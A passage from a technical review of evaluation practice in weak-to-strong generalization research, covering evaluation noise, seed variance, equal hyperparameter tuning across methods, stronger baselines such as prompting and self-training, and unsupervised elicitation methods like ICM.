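| Open-RS2 | 2.6 ± 2.9 | 0.4 ± 2.4 |
| II-Thought | 3.3 ± 2.4 | 1.7 ± 2.1 |
| STILL-3 | 6.0 ± 2.3 | 1.7 ± 2.6 |
| FastCuRL | 7.6 ± 2.0 | 4.7 ± 2.0 |
| DeepScaleR | 8.3 ± 2.6 | 8.0 ± 2.1 |

Open-RS's developers reported gains of 10 to 15%, but none of their three models was significantly better than R1-Distill in the retest. Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that only DeepScaleR improved robustly. They are somewhat too strict with the other models, because their opening chart compares average scores with the spread of R1-Distill's individual runs, and an average of ten runs is much more precise than one run. STILL-3's lead on AIME24 is 2.6 standard errors, so sampling luck alone is unlikely to explain it.

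More runs do not, however, reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of problems. R1-Distill scored 28.7% on AIME24, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs. Miller's formula then implies that the choice of 30 problems adds a standard error of about 6.7 points to its score. Averaging ten runs reduces the sampling noise from 4.8 to 1.5 points but leaves the 6.7 points unchanged. Some of this error cancels when two models are tested on the same problems, but a lead may still depend on which 30 were chosen. AIME25 provides a check with 30 new problems, and most of STILL-3's lead disappeared on them.

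### Testing a model that has not been trained

Xu and colleagues measured evaluation noise with a frozen control, an untrained copy of the model that they gave the same tests as the trained copies. Any change in its scores is measurement error.

They studied self-training, in which a model learns from its own solutions, using Qwen3-8B and mathematics problems. Each method had three rounds of training, with 256 new problems per round. The methods differed in which solutions they used:

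- **STaR** keeps the model's own solutions that reach the correct answer.
- **Majority-vote training** generates eight solutions to each problem, treats the most common answer as correct and trains on a solution that agrees with it.
- **Distillation** trains on correct solutions from a much larger model, gpt-oss-120b. It is not self-training, and it served to show whether the tests could detect a real improvement.

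Researchers increasingly count which problems a model gains or loses during training, because an average score can hide both. Xu and colleagues first did this with one greedy answer to each of 200 MATH-500 problems. Between two tests, the untrained model appeared to lose 9 problems and gain 6, a loss-to-gain ratio of 1.5. In a trained model, that ratio would look like evidence of damage.

To find out how much of this was due to batching, the team repeated the pair of tests in two ways. With 64 requests in progress at once, 16 of the 200 verdicts changed (8%). With one request at a time, 4 changed (2%). Batching was therefore the main cause. Even then, the team's requests may have shared a batch with other customers' requests, because the tests ran on a commercial service.

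Many of these changes cancel in the average, so nine losses and six gains lower accuracy by only 1.5 points, but they still add noise to a paired comparison. The untrained model's answers changed between correct and incorrect on 7.5% of the problems, almost the 8% disagreement that the earlier power calculations assumed between two different students. That rate alone would put the minimum detectable gain at 2.4 points on 1,000 items.

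Xu and colleagues replaced the single greedy answer with 128 sampled answers per problem. They counted a problem as newly solved only if its success rate rose from below half to at least 59%, and as lost only if it fell from at least half to below 41%. On MATH-500, the untrained model then lost one problem and gained none. On a larger set of 1,163 problems of medium difficulty, the share of problems whose verdict changed fell from 18.9% to 0.8%. This works because the greedy answer can change when the success rate does not, as on one MATH-500 problem where the greedy answer went from right to wrong but the success rate was 89.8% in both tests.

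With the better measure, training had effects well above the noise. On the larger set, STaR gained 149 problems and lost 106, while majority-vote training gained 145 and lost 88. An untrained model tested the same number of times typically gained 10 and lost 8. STaR's average accuracy rose by 5.6 points in the same run, so an average gain can hide many losses.

### One method, three seeds

Sampling more answers removes most evaluation noise but not the effect of the training seed. Xu and colleagues trained STaR and majority-vote students with two more seeds and compared all three on the same 175 problems:

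| Method | Seed | Problems gained | Problems lost | Loss-to-gain ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | 0 | 27 | 19 | 0.70 |
| STaR | 1 | 23 | 17 | 0.74 |
| STaR | 2 | 22 | 10 | 0.45 |
| Majority vote | 0 | 20 | 11 | 0.55 |
| Majority vote | 1 | 19 | 29 | 1.53 |
| Majority vote | 2 | 18 | 24 | 1.33 |

With seed 0, majority-vote training appears to do less damage than STaR, and it raised accuracy by 4.0 points, although that figure appears to come from the full set of 1,163 problems. With the other two seeds, it lowered accuracy by 2.8 and 1.0 points. STaR raised accuracy by between 5.6 and 6.9 points with every seed.

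Ratios of such small counts are noisy, but evaluation noise cannot explain the changes in accuracy. With 128 answers to each of 175 problems, sampling adds a standard error of at most 0.5 points to a before-and-after difference. A paper based on one training run, with seed 0, could have reported a 4-point gain with a small standard error, even though the method's average gain over three seeds was close to zero.

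### Pooling the untrained results

Xu and colleagues also examined a common test of whether training teaches a model something new. The test counts a problem as newly reachable if the original model never solved it in 128 attempts and the trained model solves it at least once. Of 60 AIME problems from 2025 and 2026, the original model failed to solve 25 in one run. In a second run, without any training, it solved 7 of those 25, so the test would have wrongly counted 28% of them as newly reachable.

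All seven had exactly one correct answer in the second test, so requiring two excluded them all. But each training experiment had begun with its own test of the same untrained model, which gave the team 11 such tests and 110 ordered pairs to compare. Across these pairs, the false rate with the stricter rule was 5.8%, so the single control run had understated it. Even four control runs could have produced estimates anywhere from 2.2% to 9.8%.

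The team therefore pooled all 11 tests, which gave 1,408 untrained answers per problem, and compared the trained model's 128 answers with this baseline using Fisher's exact test. Suppose the untrained model never solved a problem and the trained model solved it twice. If training had no effect, the chance that both correct answers among the 1,536 would fall in the trained model's 128 is about 0.7%. The team then adjusted for testing 60 problems at once. When they held out each untrained test in turn and treated it as a trained model, they found no improvements in any of the 11 cases.

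The paper did find that distillation raised AIME accuracy by 13.0, 14.7 and 15.8 points with three seeds. Majority-vote training changed accuracy by +3.3, −1.5 and +0.7 points. The untrained model had solved 22 of the problems at most five times in 1,408 attempts. Distillation significantly improved accuracy on 8 to 11 of these, depending on the seed, compared with 0 to 2 for the self-training methods. On the ten problems that the untrained model had never solved, distillation and majority-vote training did not differ significantly, so the result applies to rarely solved problems and does not establish entirely new abilities.

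On the set of medium difficulty, distillation also led the student to copy its teacher's longer style, and the share of answers that hit the length limit rose from 16.5% to 65.3% after the first round. Xu and colleagues therefore disregarded the 177 problems that this student appeared to lose. They treat answers cut off by the limit as wrong, but accuracy at that point was 61.0% while only 34.7% of answers had finished, so some must have stated the correct answer before reaching the limit. The lost problems are still hard to interpret, because the limit affected this student far more than the untrained model.

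### How far this applies to weak-to-strong experiments

Majority-vote training resembles weak-to-strong training in that some of the labels the student learns from are wrong. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, 91% to 95% of the votes were correct on the training problems used with the larger set, and 70% to 81% on the harder ones used for AIME. STaR and distillation are less similar because both use the correct answers to select solutions.

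The spread between seeds that Xu and colleagues found probably does not carry over directly to weak-to-strong experiments. A self-trained model generates new labels in each round, so an early difference between two runs can change what they learn later, whereas in a standard weak-to-strong experiment the supervisor's labels are fixed before the student starts training. Xu and colleagues also used only one model family for their main results, and loss-to-gain ratios are less stable than the accuracies that weak-to-strong papers report. Their results show that a method's apparent benefit can reverse with the seed, but they do not show how often this happens with a weak-to-strong student.

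The evidence on evaluation noise applies more directly, because this noise depends on how researchers test a model, not on how they trained it. It gives little reason to doubt a small gain on yes-or-no tasks scored from probabilities, where the training seed and the choice of test items matter far more. It gives more reason to doubt small gains in mathematics, where trust filtering's median lead was only 0.7 points. Yuan and colleagues found that changing only the hardware and batch size produced standard deviations of 0.8 to 1.6 points on the 500 problems of MATH500.

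Researchers could measure this noise in a particular experiment by testing one finished student several times, without any more training. To include the noise from training as well, they could train the naive baseline with several seeds and compare those runs with each other, using the same analysis as for the new method.

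## What happens when every method is tuned equally

Many papers compare the best version of a new method, found by an extensive search over its settings, with a baseline left at its defaults. Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO*, describe this as common practice in research on human preferences. This unequal tuning can create a gain in two ways. The search may find better settings for the new method, when a similar search would have improved the baseline too. It also gives the new method more chances of a lucky run. Several groups have repeated published comparisons with larger and more equal tuning budgets, where a method's budget is the number of settings researchers try before reporting its score.

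### The best of several equal runs

Suppose a method's settings make no difference, and its scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point. Trying k settings once each then amounts to drawing k random scores. If Φ(x) is the probability that one score falls below x, all k fall below x with probability Φ(x)^k. The average of the highest score is therefore

expected best = ∫ x · k · φ(x) · Φ(x)^(k − 1) dx

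where x is the distance from the true mean in points and φ is the normal bell curve. The result is about 1.2 points for k = 5, 1.5 points for k = 10 and 2.5 points for k = 100. The table shows the average lead of a new method that is exactly as good as the baseline, in points:

| Settings tried for the new method | Baseline: 1 setting | Baseline: 5 settings | Baseline: 10 settings |
|---|---|---|---|
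| 5 | 1.2 | 0 | −0.4 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 1.0 |

Trying ten times as many settings raises the best score by 1 to 1.5 points here, which is as large as many of the gains reported in weak-to-strong papers. In the image experiments of Jeon and colleagues, the published tuning ranges allowed 192 combinations of settings for RAVEN and 16 for simpler methods. Even if all combinations were equally good, RAVEN's best tuning run would lead by about one standard deviation by chance.

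How much this luck inflates the published score depends on what researchers do after picking the winning run. Suppose they try ten equally good settings and pick the one that scores highest on a held-out validation set. Suppose also that luck in training and luck in the choice of validation items each have a standard deviation of 1 point, which for the items is typical of a set of 1,000 at 90% accuracy. The winner's validation score will be 2.2 points too high on average. Testing the same trained model on new items removes the luck from the validation items, but its score will still average 1.1 points above the method's true average. Removing that excess requires retraining with new seeds, so a separate test set is not enough when the claim is about a training method.

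### Scores at different budgets

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, recommend that researchers publish a curve instead of a single best score. The curve gives the expected best validation score for every budget up to the one they used. It requires no extra training, because the scores from an ordinary random search are enough:

expected best of n = sum over all observed scores v of v · [P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ]

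P(V ≤ v) is the share of trials that scored v or less, and the bracket is the probability that the best of n random trials scores exactly v. Suppose four trials scored 80, 82, 83 and 87. For n = 2, the bracket equals 1/16, 3/16, 5/16 and 7/16 for these scores, so the expected best score is 84.4, compared with 83.0 for a single trial.

In *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) prove that this estimate is biased downward, because the formula allows the same trial to be drawn twice. Averaging the higher score over the six pairs of different trials gives an unbiased estimate of 84.8.

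Such curves can cross, so the better method can depend on the tuning budget. Dodge and colleagues tried 50 random settings each for logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, and a convolutional neural network on a sentiment task with five classes. Logistic regression had higher expected accuracy with fewer than ten trials, and the neural network did with more. They also re-examined a published claim that keeping a certain language model fixed works better than finetuning it. With less than two hours of budget, a simpler method without the language model did best. The claim held for budgets of about six hours to one day, but finetuning did best with ten days.

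The curve can rise because of better settings or because of luck. Even if every setting is equally good, it rises by 1.5 standard deviations between one trial and ten, so researchers also need to rerun the winning settings with new seeds.

### Re-tuned baselines in pretraining

The problem predates current language models. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) used a large automatic search to tune several network designs. The standard LSTM, which dates from the 1990s, outperformed the newer designs that had been reported to improve on it.

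*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compares optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a model's weights during training, after tuning each one equally. Developers of new optimizers typically claim to reach a given loss 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the standard choice. For a model with 100 million parameters, changing only the learning rate in a widely copied AdamW recipe made training up to twice as fast, which is as large as most of the claimed gains.

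The team tuned AdamW and ten alternatives by the same procedure. For six combinations of model size and amount of data, they varied one setting at a time, kept a new value if it lowered the validation loss by more than 0.003, and repeated this until no change helped. For six larger combinations, they searched only the settings whose best values had shifted with scale. For the largest models, with 1.2 billion parameters, they extrapolated the settings from the smaller models.

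No alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast as the tuned AdamW. Optimizers that treat each layer's weights as a matrix, such as Muon and Soap, were still consistently about 1.3 times as fast on models with up to 520 million parameters. At 1.2 billion parameters, the advantage fell to about 1.1 times and no longer improved results on other tests. AdamW averaged 67.15% on ten benchmarks, and Muon averaged 66.98%. Soap's developers had tuned their baseline separately, and Wen and colleagues note that the developers' claim of a 1.4 times speedup came closest to the measured gain.

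Using the same settings for every method doesn't make a comparison fair, because the best settings can differ between methods. The best weight decay, a setting that keeps weights small, was about 0.6 for the optimizer Lion and 0.1 for AdamW. In one experiment, doubling the learning rate of another optimizer, Soap, from its best value erased Soap's advantage over a competitor.

Even careful re-tuning studies can disagree. Another group compared many of the same optimizers at about the same time and found that one called Mars outperformed Muon, while Wen and colleagues found the opposite. Wen and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the other group's smaller batches, and partly to its less extensive search over learning rates for larger models.

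### Re-tuned learning rates in finetuning

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a finetuning method, so it is closer to weak-to-strong training. It leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones, whose number depends on a setting called the rank. *Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026) examined 64 papers on improved versions of LoRA. Of these, 46 kept the learning rate fixed, and only one considered learning rate, batch size and rank together.

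They then compared nine of these variants with ordinary LoRA across a wide range of learning rates. The table shows some of their results for PiSSA, a variant that starts the added weights from the most important directions in the original weights. The model is Gemma-3-1B, the batch size is 64, and each score is the average accuracy in mathematics over three runs.

| Learning rate | LoRA | PiSSA | PiSSA's lead |
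|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 9.1 | 13.7 | 4.6 |
| 0.0002 | 17.5 | 20.7 | 3.1 |
| 0.00063 | 20.5 | 19.1 | −1.4 |
| 0.0011 | 19.8 | 15.5 | −4.3 |
| Best for each method | 20.5 | 20.7 | 0.2 |

A paper that used a learning rate of 0.0002 for both methods could have reported a convincing 3-point gain, and running more seeds would only have made that gain look more certain. When each method uses its best learning rate, the lead is 0.2 points, with a standard error of about 0.6.

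On a small Qwen model, the peak scores of all ten methods were within 0.84 points of each other. Across the other models and tasks, the range was sometimes larger, up to about 2 points. Lee and colleagues conclude that ordinary LoRA may be sufficient, but this range is as wide as many of the gains reported in weak-to-strong papers. With three runs per method and a standard deviation of 0.8 points, their experiment would reliably detect only gains of about 1.8 points or more, so it can't rule out a true gain of 1 point. It does show that large gains can come from a badly chosen learning rate.

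Some small advantages may be real. The variant DoRA beat ordinary LoRA by 1.1 points in mathematics and 0.95 in programming at rank 8. Lee and colleagues also mention LoRA-One but did not test it. Its developers found an improvement of about 2% even after searching a full range of learning rates.

*Beware of the Batch Size* (Lee and Lee, 2026) explains a contradiction in this literature. PiSSA and MiLoRA, a variant that starts from the least important directions instead of the most important, had both beaten ordinary LoRA on what seemed to be the same benchmarks. The original papers had used different batch sizes. When Lee and Lee tuned the learning rate separately for each batch size, PiSSA did better with large batches and MiLoRA with small ones, as in those papers. Once they also tuned ordinary LoRA's batch size, it had the highest overall score in mathematics.

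Classification scores may be less sensitive to tuning near the best settings. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports that LoRA's average score on classification tasks rose from 54.2 at a learning rate of 0.000001 to 90.8 at 0.0005, but was already 90.0 at 0.0002. Several variants beat LoRA at low learning rates, but their advantage shrank as LoRA approached its peak.

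The same concern applies to new losses for weak-to-strong training. Yao and colleagues used one learning rate for both forward and reverse KL, but the two losses push the student with different force. If s is the student's probability and w the supervisor's, the push on the student's raw output (before its conversion to a probability) is s − w for forward KL. For reverse KL it is

s · (1 − s) · [ln(s/(1 − s)) − ln(w/(1 − w))]

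When the weak model's probability w is 0.7 and the strong model's probability s is 0.95, the gradient with respect to the strong model's logit is 0.25 for forward KL and 0.10 for reverse KL. When w is 0.99 and s is 0.5, the gradients are −0.49 and −1.15. The reverse KL gradient is therefore less than half as large in the first case and more than twice as large in the second. Reverse KL did better in all 12 settings, which is good evidence that it works better at the learning rate used. A search over learning rates for each loss would show whether it also does better when each loss has its best learning rate.

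### Re-tuned preference training

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of replies to make the preferred reply in each pair more likely. It has many variants, most of which change the loss. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with DPO and with each of 19 variants, using five seeds per method, and tested the resulting models on school mathematics. No variant was significantly better than DPO after a correction for the number of comparisons. Li compares this with a 2018 study by Lucic and colleagues, in which most variants of a type of image generator did no better than the original.

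This result is weaker evidence against small gains than it seems. DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points, and the corrected significance threshold was 0.0026 instead of 0.05. If the variants were equally noisy, the smallest detectable gain would be at least 5.5 points. One variant, ORPO, led by 4.1 points (p = 0.013), which missed the threshold but may well be a real improvement. Li also used the same learning rate and the same value of β, which controls the strength of the preference signal, for all methods, so the methods were not equally tuned.

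The results for SimPO, a variant that adjusts for the length of a reply, show how much depends on these choices:

| Experiment | Settings | SimPO compared with DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Li, 1.5 billion parameters | Same for both | 11.5 points worse |
| Li, 7 billion parameters | Same for both | 2.0 points better |
| *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, 8 billion parameters | Search for SimPO | 1.0 point worse |
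| Ahrabian and colleagues, Phi-3 Medium | Search for both | 2.7% higher reward score |

Li appears to have used a β of 0.1 for SimPO. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), which used preference pairs built from the replies of two weaker models, searched values from 2 to 10, and Ahrabian and colleagues tried 1 to 2.5. An unsuitable β may explain part of SimPO's large deficit in the smaller model, although SimPO did well with the same β in the larger one.

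Ahrabian and colleagues used about 86,000 GPU hours on their search and found that the methods performed similarly at their best settings. SimPO's advantage was clearer at less favorable settings. DPO's win rate against SimPO was 47.5% when each method used its best settings, but 44.3% when each used the settings at the 75th percentile of its own trials. SimPO also had the higher average score across all settings. This gain remained when the methods were tuned equally, and it matters to anyone who can run only a few trials. SimPO had 24 combinations of method-specific settings and DPO had five, which could inflate SimPO's best score but not its average.

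A hyperparameter search also has to select settings by the right measure. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik (2026) trained models of several sizes with a dense grid of DPO settings. The settings with the lowest validation loss were only weakly related to those that did best on benchmarks. Mahadik concludes that researchers need to tune DPO for each model, dataset and measure of success.

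### Tuning without the correct answers

In all of these studies, researchers could tune with correct labels or with the benchmark they cared about. Honest tuning in a weak-to-strong experiment cannot use correct answers. The obvious substitute is to tune for agreement with the supervisor on held-out examples, but this can lead researchers to choose the wrong student.

Suppose a supervisor is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions. On the questions the supervisor gets right, students A and B are both right 95% of the time. On the questions it gets wrong, A is right 40% of the time and B 60%.

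| | Accuracy | Agreement with the supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Student A | 84% | 88% |
| Student B | 88% | 84% |

Tuning by agreement would select A, although B is 4 points more accurate. If the supervisor made random errors at a rate e below 50%, more accurate students would agree with it more often, because a student with accuracy a would agree on a share a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e of questions. Tuning by agreement can fail because students learn to copy some of the supervisor's errors. Burns and colleagues found that in a few of its most successful cases, the auxiliary confidence loss produced students like B, whose accuracy was higher than their agreement with the supervisor.

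The choice of when to stop training gives an idea of what access to ground truth is worth. Burns and colleagues compared stopping at the step with the best ground-truth accuracy, which they call cheating, with two alternatives:

| Task | Alternative | Advantage of ground-truth stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | End of training | 15 points of PGR |
| Language tasks | Best agreement with weak labels | 10 points of PGR |
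| Reward modeling | End of training | About 5 points of PGR |

These figures include some luck, because the best of many noisy measurements tends to be too high, as the team acknowledges.

The experiments of Lang and colleagues allow a comparison between OpenAI's figures and typical gains. Ten points of PGR correspond to about 1 point of accuracy with their Qwen supervisor and 2.3 to 2.9 points with GPT-2. Their method's median lead was 1.0 point over the best rival and 2.6 over naive finetuning. If OpenAI's figures carry over to such models, using ground truth to choose the stopping point for only one of two methods could produce a lead of about the same size. Nothing suggests that Lang and colleagues did this, but a results table would not reveal it if they had. Researchers therefore need to state which labels they used to choose the stopping point and every other setting.

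Giving both methods ground-truth stopping would also bias the comparison, because it helps naive finetuning more. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, ground-truth stopping added 15 points of PGR to naive finetuning compared with stopping on weak labels, but only about 5 to the confidence loss. The confidence loss already keeps the student from copying many of the supervisor's errors, so stopping at the right time helps it less. Its lead would shrink by about 10 points, which hardly matters for a lead of 55 points but could eliminate a small one.

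### The safeguards in the 2023 paper

Burns and colleagues repeatedly scored students against ground truth, but they tuned settings only on smaller models and eight of the 22 language datasets. That left 14 datasets and GPT-4 for a fairer test. The paper omits the datasets' names but identifies the eight tuning datasets by number, so readers can check in its charts whether the confidence loss helped as much on the others.

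Tuning and evaluation are not fully separate. The headline median covers all 22 datasets, including the eight used for tuning. The team also gave the confidence term a higher maximum weight for the largest students, and the paper does not explain how they chose that value without using the largest model.

The team also chose between methods. An appendix describes at least eight other ideas that gave little or no consistent improvement, such as stronger regularization and losses designed for noisy labels. The team notes that they did not tune each of these optimally and that some might work with better tuning. One of them, the product loss, did poorly compared with the confidence loss in their preliminary experiments, but the two had almost the same average accuracy in Lang and colleagues' later comparison.

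### A fair protocol

A fair comparison needs equal budgets, tuning that respects the limits on ground truth, and new runs for the final test. One way to combine these is:

1. Before the first run, write down the range of settings for each method and give every method the same number of random trials, including the baseline. Designs that the researchers tried and abandoned count towards the new method's budget.
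2. Search the learning rate and the length of training for every method. If the best value lies at the edge of the range, extend the range.
3. Choose settings by agreement with held-out weak labels, or by ground truth on separate development datasets and smaller models. Use the same rule for every method.
4. Fix the settings, then retrain each method with new seeds and new supervisors. The seed is not a setting to optimise, whether a person or an automated agent runs the search.
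5. Test on datasets and a student model that played no part in the tuning.
6. Publish the curve of expected best score against budget, and state how often anyone evaluated a student against ground truth. Results tuned on the test task's ground truth can appear separately, as an estimate of what better tuning might achieve.

Researchers should also check that changing the seed changes the result. Li discovered after the first experiments that a software error had made some runs with different seeds identical, so several standard deviations were zero.

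Step 3 involves a compromise. Tuning for agreement with weak labels can reward copying those labels, while settings tuned on other datasets and smaller models may not transfer. Wen and colleagues found that the best values for most settings stayed the same as models grew, but the best learning rate usually changed. Mahadik's results suggest that DPO settings shouldn't be transferred at all. Researchers could tune both ways and check whether the new method performs best each time.

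Giving every method the same number of tuning trials also puts a method with many settings at a disadvantage, because the trials cover less of its range. Anyone who uses the method faces the same difficulty, and the curve of performance against number of trials shows whether more trials would overcome it.

The tuning need not take much compute. With 20 trials per method on each of eight development datasets, comparing two methods takes 320 runs of a small student. Testing both methods on 14 other datasets, with three new runs per method on each, takes 84 runs of the large student. With 1,000 test items per dataset and the same noise as in the earlier power calculations (d at 8% and σ at 1 point), this experiment could detect an average gain of about 0.9 points.

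## Whether gains remain against simpler and stronger baselines

Equal tuning makes a comparison with naive finetuning fair, but naive finetuning may be the wrong baseline. A student can beat a naively finetuned one and still do worse than the same model would with a short prompt and no weak labels. In the *Trust Functions* experiment described earlier, the student led its supervisor by 30.7 points before any training, and naive finetuning raised that lead to only 31.6 points.

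Weak labels add more in other experiments. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* reports averages over 180 training runs, covering 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. The strong models scored 75.1% before training on weak labels and 82.5% afterwards, which was higher than their supervisors' 79.2%.

Each of the following baselines tests a different explanation for a new method's gain:

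| Baseline | Labels it uses | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompting (no examples in the prompt) | None | The strong model could already do the task |
| Few-shot prompting (a few labelled examples in the prompt) | A few weak labels | The model only needed to recognise the task |
| Naive finetuning with early stopping | Weak labels | The method avoids training for too long |
| Naive finetuning with regularization | Weak labels | The method limits how far training changes the student |
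| Self-training | The student's own answers | The student's own knowledge produces the gain |
| Ensemble of equal compute | Weak labels | Extra computing produces the gain |

Anthropic's 2026 search used another kind of baseline, the score that two researchers reached in a week.

Where correct labels exist, researchers can also train the strong model on them directly. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) makes this comparison with an "outperforming ratio", the excess error of a strong model trained on the supervisor's small set of correct labels divided by that of the weak-to-strong student. If the ratio is below 1, direct training is both more accurate and cheaper. This baseline doesn't apply to tasks that people cannot label correctly, but correct labels for easier questions can also provide a strong baseline. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024),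 training on easy questions closed 70% to 100% of the performance gap between no training and training on hard ones. The selective method of Lang and colleagues uses correct answers to ARC science questions, so it should also have to beat a student trained on those answers alone.

### Prompting the strong model

Burns and colleagues compared prompting with finetuning on seven of their language tasks. Each prompt described the task in a sentence or two and asked for a 1 or a 0. Prompting did badly with most model sizes, even when the prompt included five correctly labelled examples. On many of the tasks, prompting the largest models with five such examples was competitive with finetuning on correct labels. When the prompts used the weak supervisor's labels instead, prompting the largest students matched or beat naive finetuning on weak labels.

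One objection to the whole design is that if a handful of examples recovers much of the gap, the strong model can already do the task, and the weak labels mainly specify which task to do. But finetuning with the auxiliary confidence loss still generally did better than few-shot prompting with weak labels, on average over the seven tasks, so the confidence loss did more than make up for a poor baseline. A one-point gain over naive finetuning doesn't show this for a new method, because a prompt might beat naive finetuning too.

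Burns and colleagues also suspect that their setup favors prompting over finetuning, because the models had probably read questions much like the test questions during pretraining. They did not test this conjecture on language tasks. If it is right, researchers should include tasks the model is unlikely to have read about, but still report the prompting scores.

The chess students that fell below the same model's zero-shot score could already play reasonably well before the experiment, because their pretraining data included games by players rated 1800 or higher.

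Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024) give an example of such damage in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*. They finetuned GPT-3.5 to answer questions like a pirate, using sample answers from the smaller Falcon 7B. Falcon's answers had the right style but got many facts wrong, such as naming John Wayne as the actor who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*. After finetuning, GPT-3.5 failed to list words that rhyme with "instruct", which the original model did easily.

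Their alternative puts some of the weak answers in a prompt and asks the strong model to answer the remaining questions again. With this method, GPT-3.5 kept the pirate style and correctly named Paul Newman. Researchers can finetune on the new answers or use the prompt alone. Somerstep and colleagues prove that, in a simple linear model, naive finetuning cannot reduce error below a certain level, because it can only compromise between the supervisor's bias and the original model's bias. The theorem depends on the linear model's assumptions, and naive finetuning did much better in the OpenAI experiments. But relabelling is easy to try, so it is a baseline that a new training method should beat.

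### Early stopping, regularization and self-training

On language tasks, stopping by agreement with held-out weak labels raised PGR by about 5 points over training to the end, based on the two early-stopping figures given earlier. In Lang and colleagues' experiments, 5 points of PGR equals about 0.5 to 1.4 points of accuracy, depending on the supervisor. A method that keeps students from copying their supervisor's errors could gain that much over a baseline that trains for too long. Burns and colleagues did not use early stopping for chess or reward modeling.

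Regularization did not improve results. The methods tested were stronger weight decay, dropout (which switches off random parts of the network during training), LoRA with several ranks, a running average of the weights, and training only a new output layer before finetuning the rest. A possible reason is that the large students were already poor at imitating the supervisor's errors. Regularization might matter more for students that fit weak labels closely, so the result may not hold for other models.

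They also tested training only on the 5% to 20% of labels in each class that the supervisor was most confident about. This simple filter helped when the weak labels were about 60% accurate but not when they were 70% to 80% accurate. It is a natural baseline for methods that select labels, such as trust filtering.

A more elaborate method can be a weaker baseline than a simple one. In Lang and colleagues' experiments on BoolQ with GPT-2 as the supervisor, the confidence loss had a PGR of −10.8%, while naive finetuning's PGR was positive. The selective method's PGR was 14.9%, but its 25.7-point lead over the confidence loss is weak evidence of how it compares with the best simple method.

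The confidence loss raises a question about self-training. For the largest students, α, the weight on the student's own rounded answer, rises to 0.75. The blended label is then at least 0.75 when the student answers yes and at most 0.25 when it answers no, whatever the supervisor's label. Once α passes 0.5, about 13% of the way through training, the supervisor's label can make the target less certain but cannot reverse it.

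From then on, the method is close to self-training. One useful control would be to train the student on weak labels for the first 13% of the steps and on its own answers for the rest. Another would be to start from the answers to a few-shot prompt and use no supervisor. If either did as well as the confidence loss, most of the weak labels would be unnecessary.

### Tests of elicitation without labels

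Research on unsupervised elicitation, which tries to draw out what a model knows without any correct labels, provides evidence on such controls. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, propose internal coherence maximization (ICM), which searches for a set of labels with a high score:

score = α · (sum of the log-probabilities of each label, given all the others) − (number of contradictions)

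Here α only sets the balance between the two terms. The search typically starts with eight randomly labelled examples. At each step it picks an example, gives it the label that the model finds most probable in light of the others, and corrects any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises, and occasionally if it falls. The model then trains on the finished labels. These are the accuracies in percent, averaged over three runs for the trained models:

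| Task | Test items | No training | GPT-4o's labels | ICM | Reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (judging solutions to school mathematics) | 2,971 | 48 | 75.1 | 77.0 | 78.1 (correct) |
| TruthfulQA (judging answers about misconceptions) | 1,000 | 60 | 81.9 | 90.9 | 92.0 (correct) |
| Alpaca (choosing the better reply) | 933 | 50 | 65.2 | 68.0 | 65.5 (one human per item) |

ICM comes within 1.1 points of correct labels on the first two tasks. Its 2.5-point lead over human labels on Alpaca is less certain. Considering only item noise, the smallest gain detectable with 933 items is 2.6 points if one model is right and the other wrong on 8% of items, and 4.1 points if this happens on 20%.

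Much simpler methods recover most of the same gap. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, tested several on the same datasets. Prompts with randomly labelled examples recovered 53% to 93% of the gap between zero-shot prompting and prompts with many correct examples. Random labels carry no information about the right answers, but the examples show the model the format and subject of the task. On Alpaca, a prompt with one randomly labelled example scored within a point of prompts with correct labels. But on a fourth dataset, where the task was to guess the gender of a blog's author, random labels lowered accuracy below the zero-shot score.

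A slightly more complex method uses the model's answers from one round of prompting as the examples for the next, after correcting contradictions. It recovered 83% to 100% of the gap with prompting and 91% to 99% with finetuning. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation for why such methods work well. It treats them, along with ICM, as searches for answers that are jointly probable under the pretrained model, so that the model's existing knowledge acts as regularization.

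It is hard to tell whether ICM beats these methods. Shrivastava and colleagues took ICM's scores from the original paper, whose prompts ended in an unnecessary space. Removing the space improved zero-shot prompting slightly and prompting with random labels more. They could not reproduce ICM with the original code and settings. On Alpaca, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then fell to 46% before the search had labelled 256 examples. On TruthfulQA, the consistency rule uses the correct labels to decide which answers must agree. This helps ICM and the multi-round method but not plain prompting.

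A poor prompt can also create an apparent gap. On the blog dataset, the ICM paper reported about 65% zero-shot accuracy and about 80% with correct labels in the prompt, which left a gap of 15 points to recover. Shrivastava and colleagues measured about 75% and 78%, a gap of 3 points. One point of accuracy is 7% of the wider gap and 33% of the narrower one.

The simple methods have clear limits. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested prompting and linear probes (simple classifiers that read the model's internal activations) on harder data:

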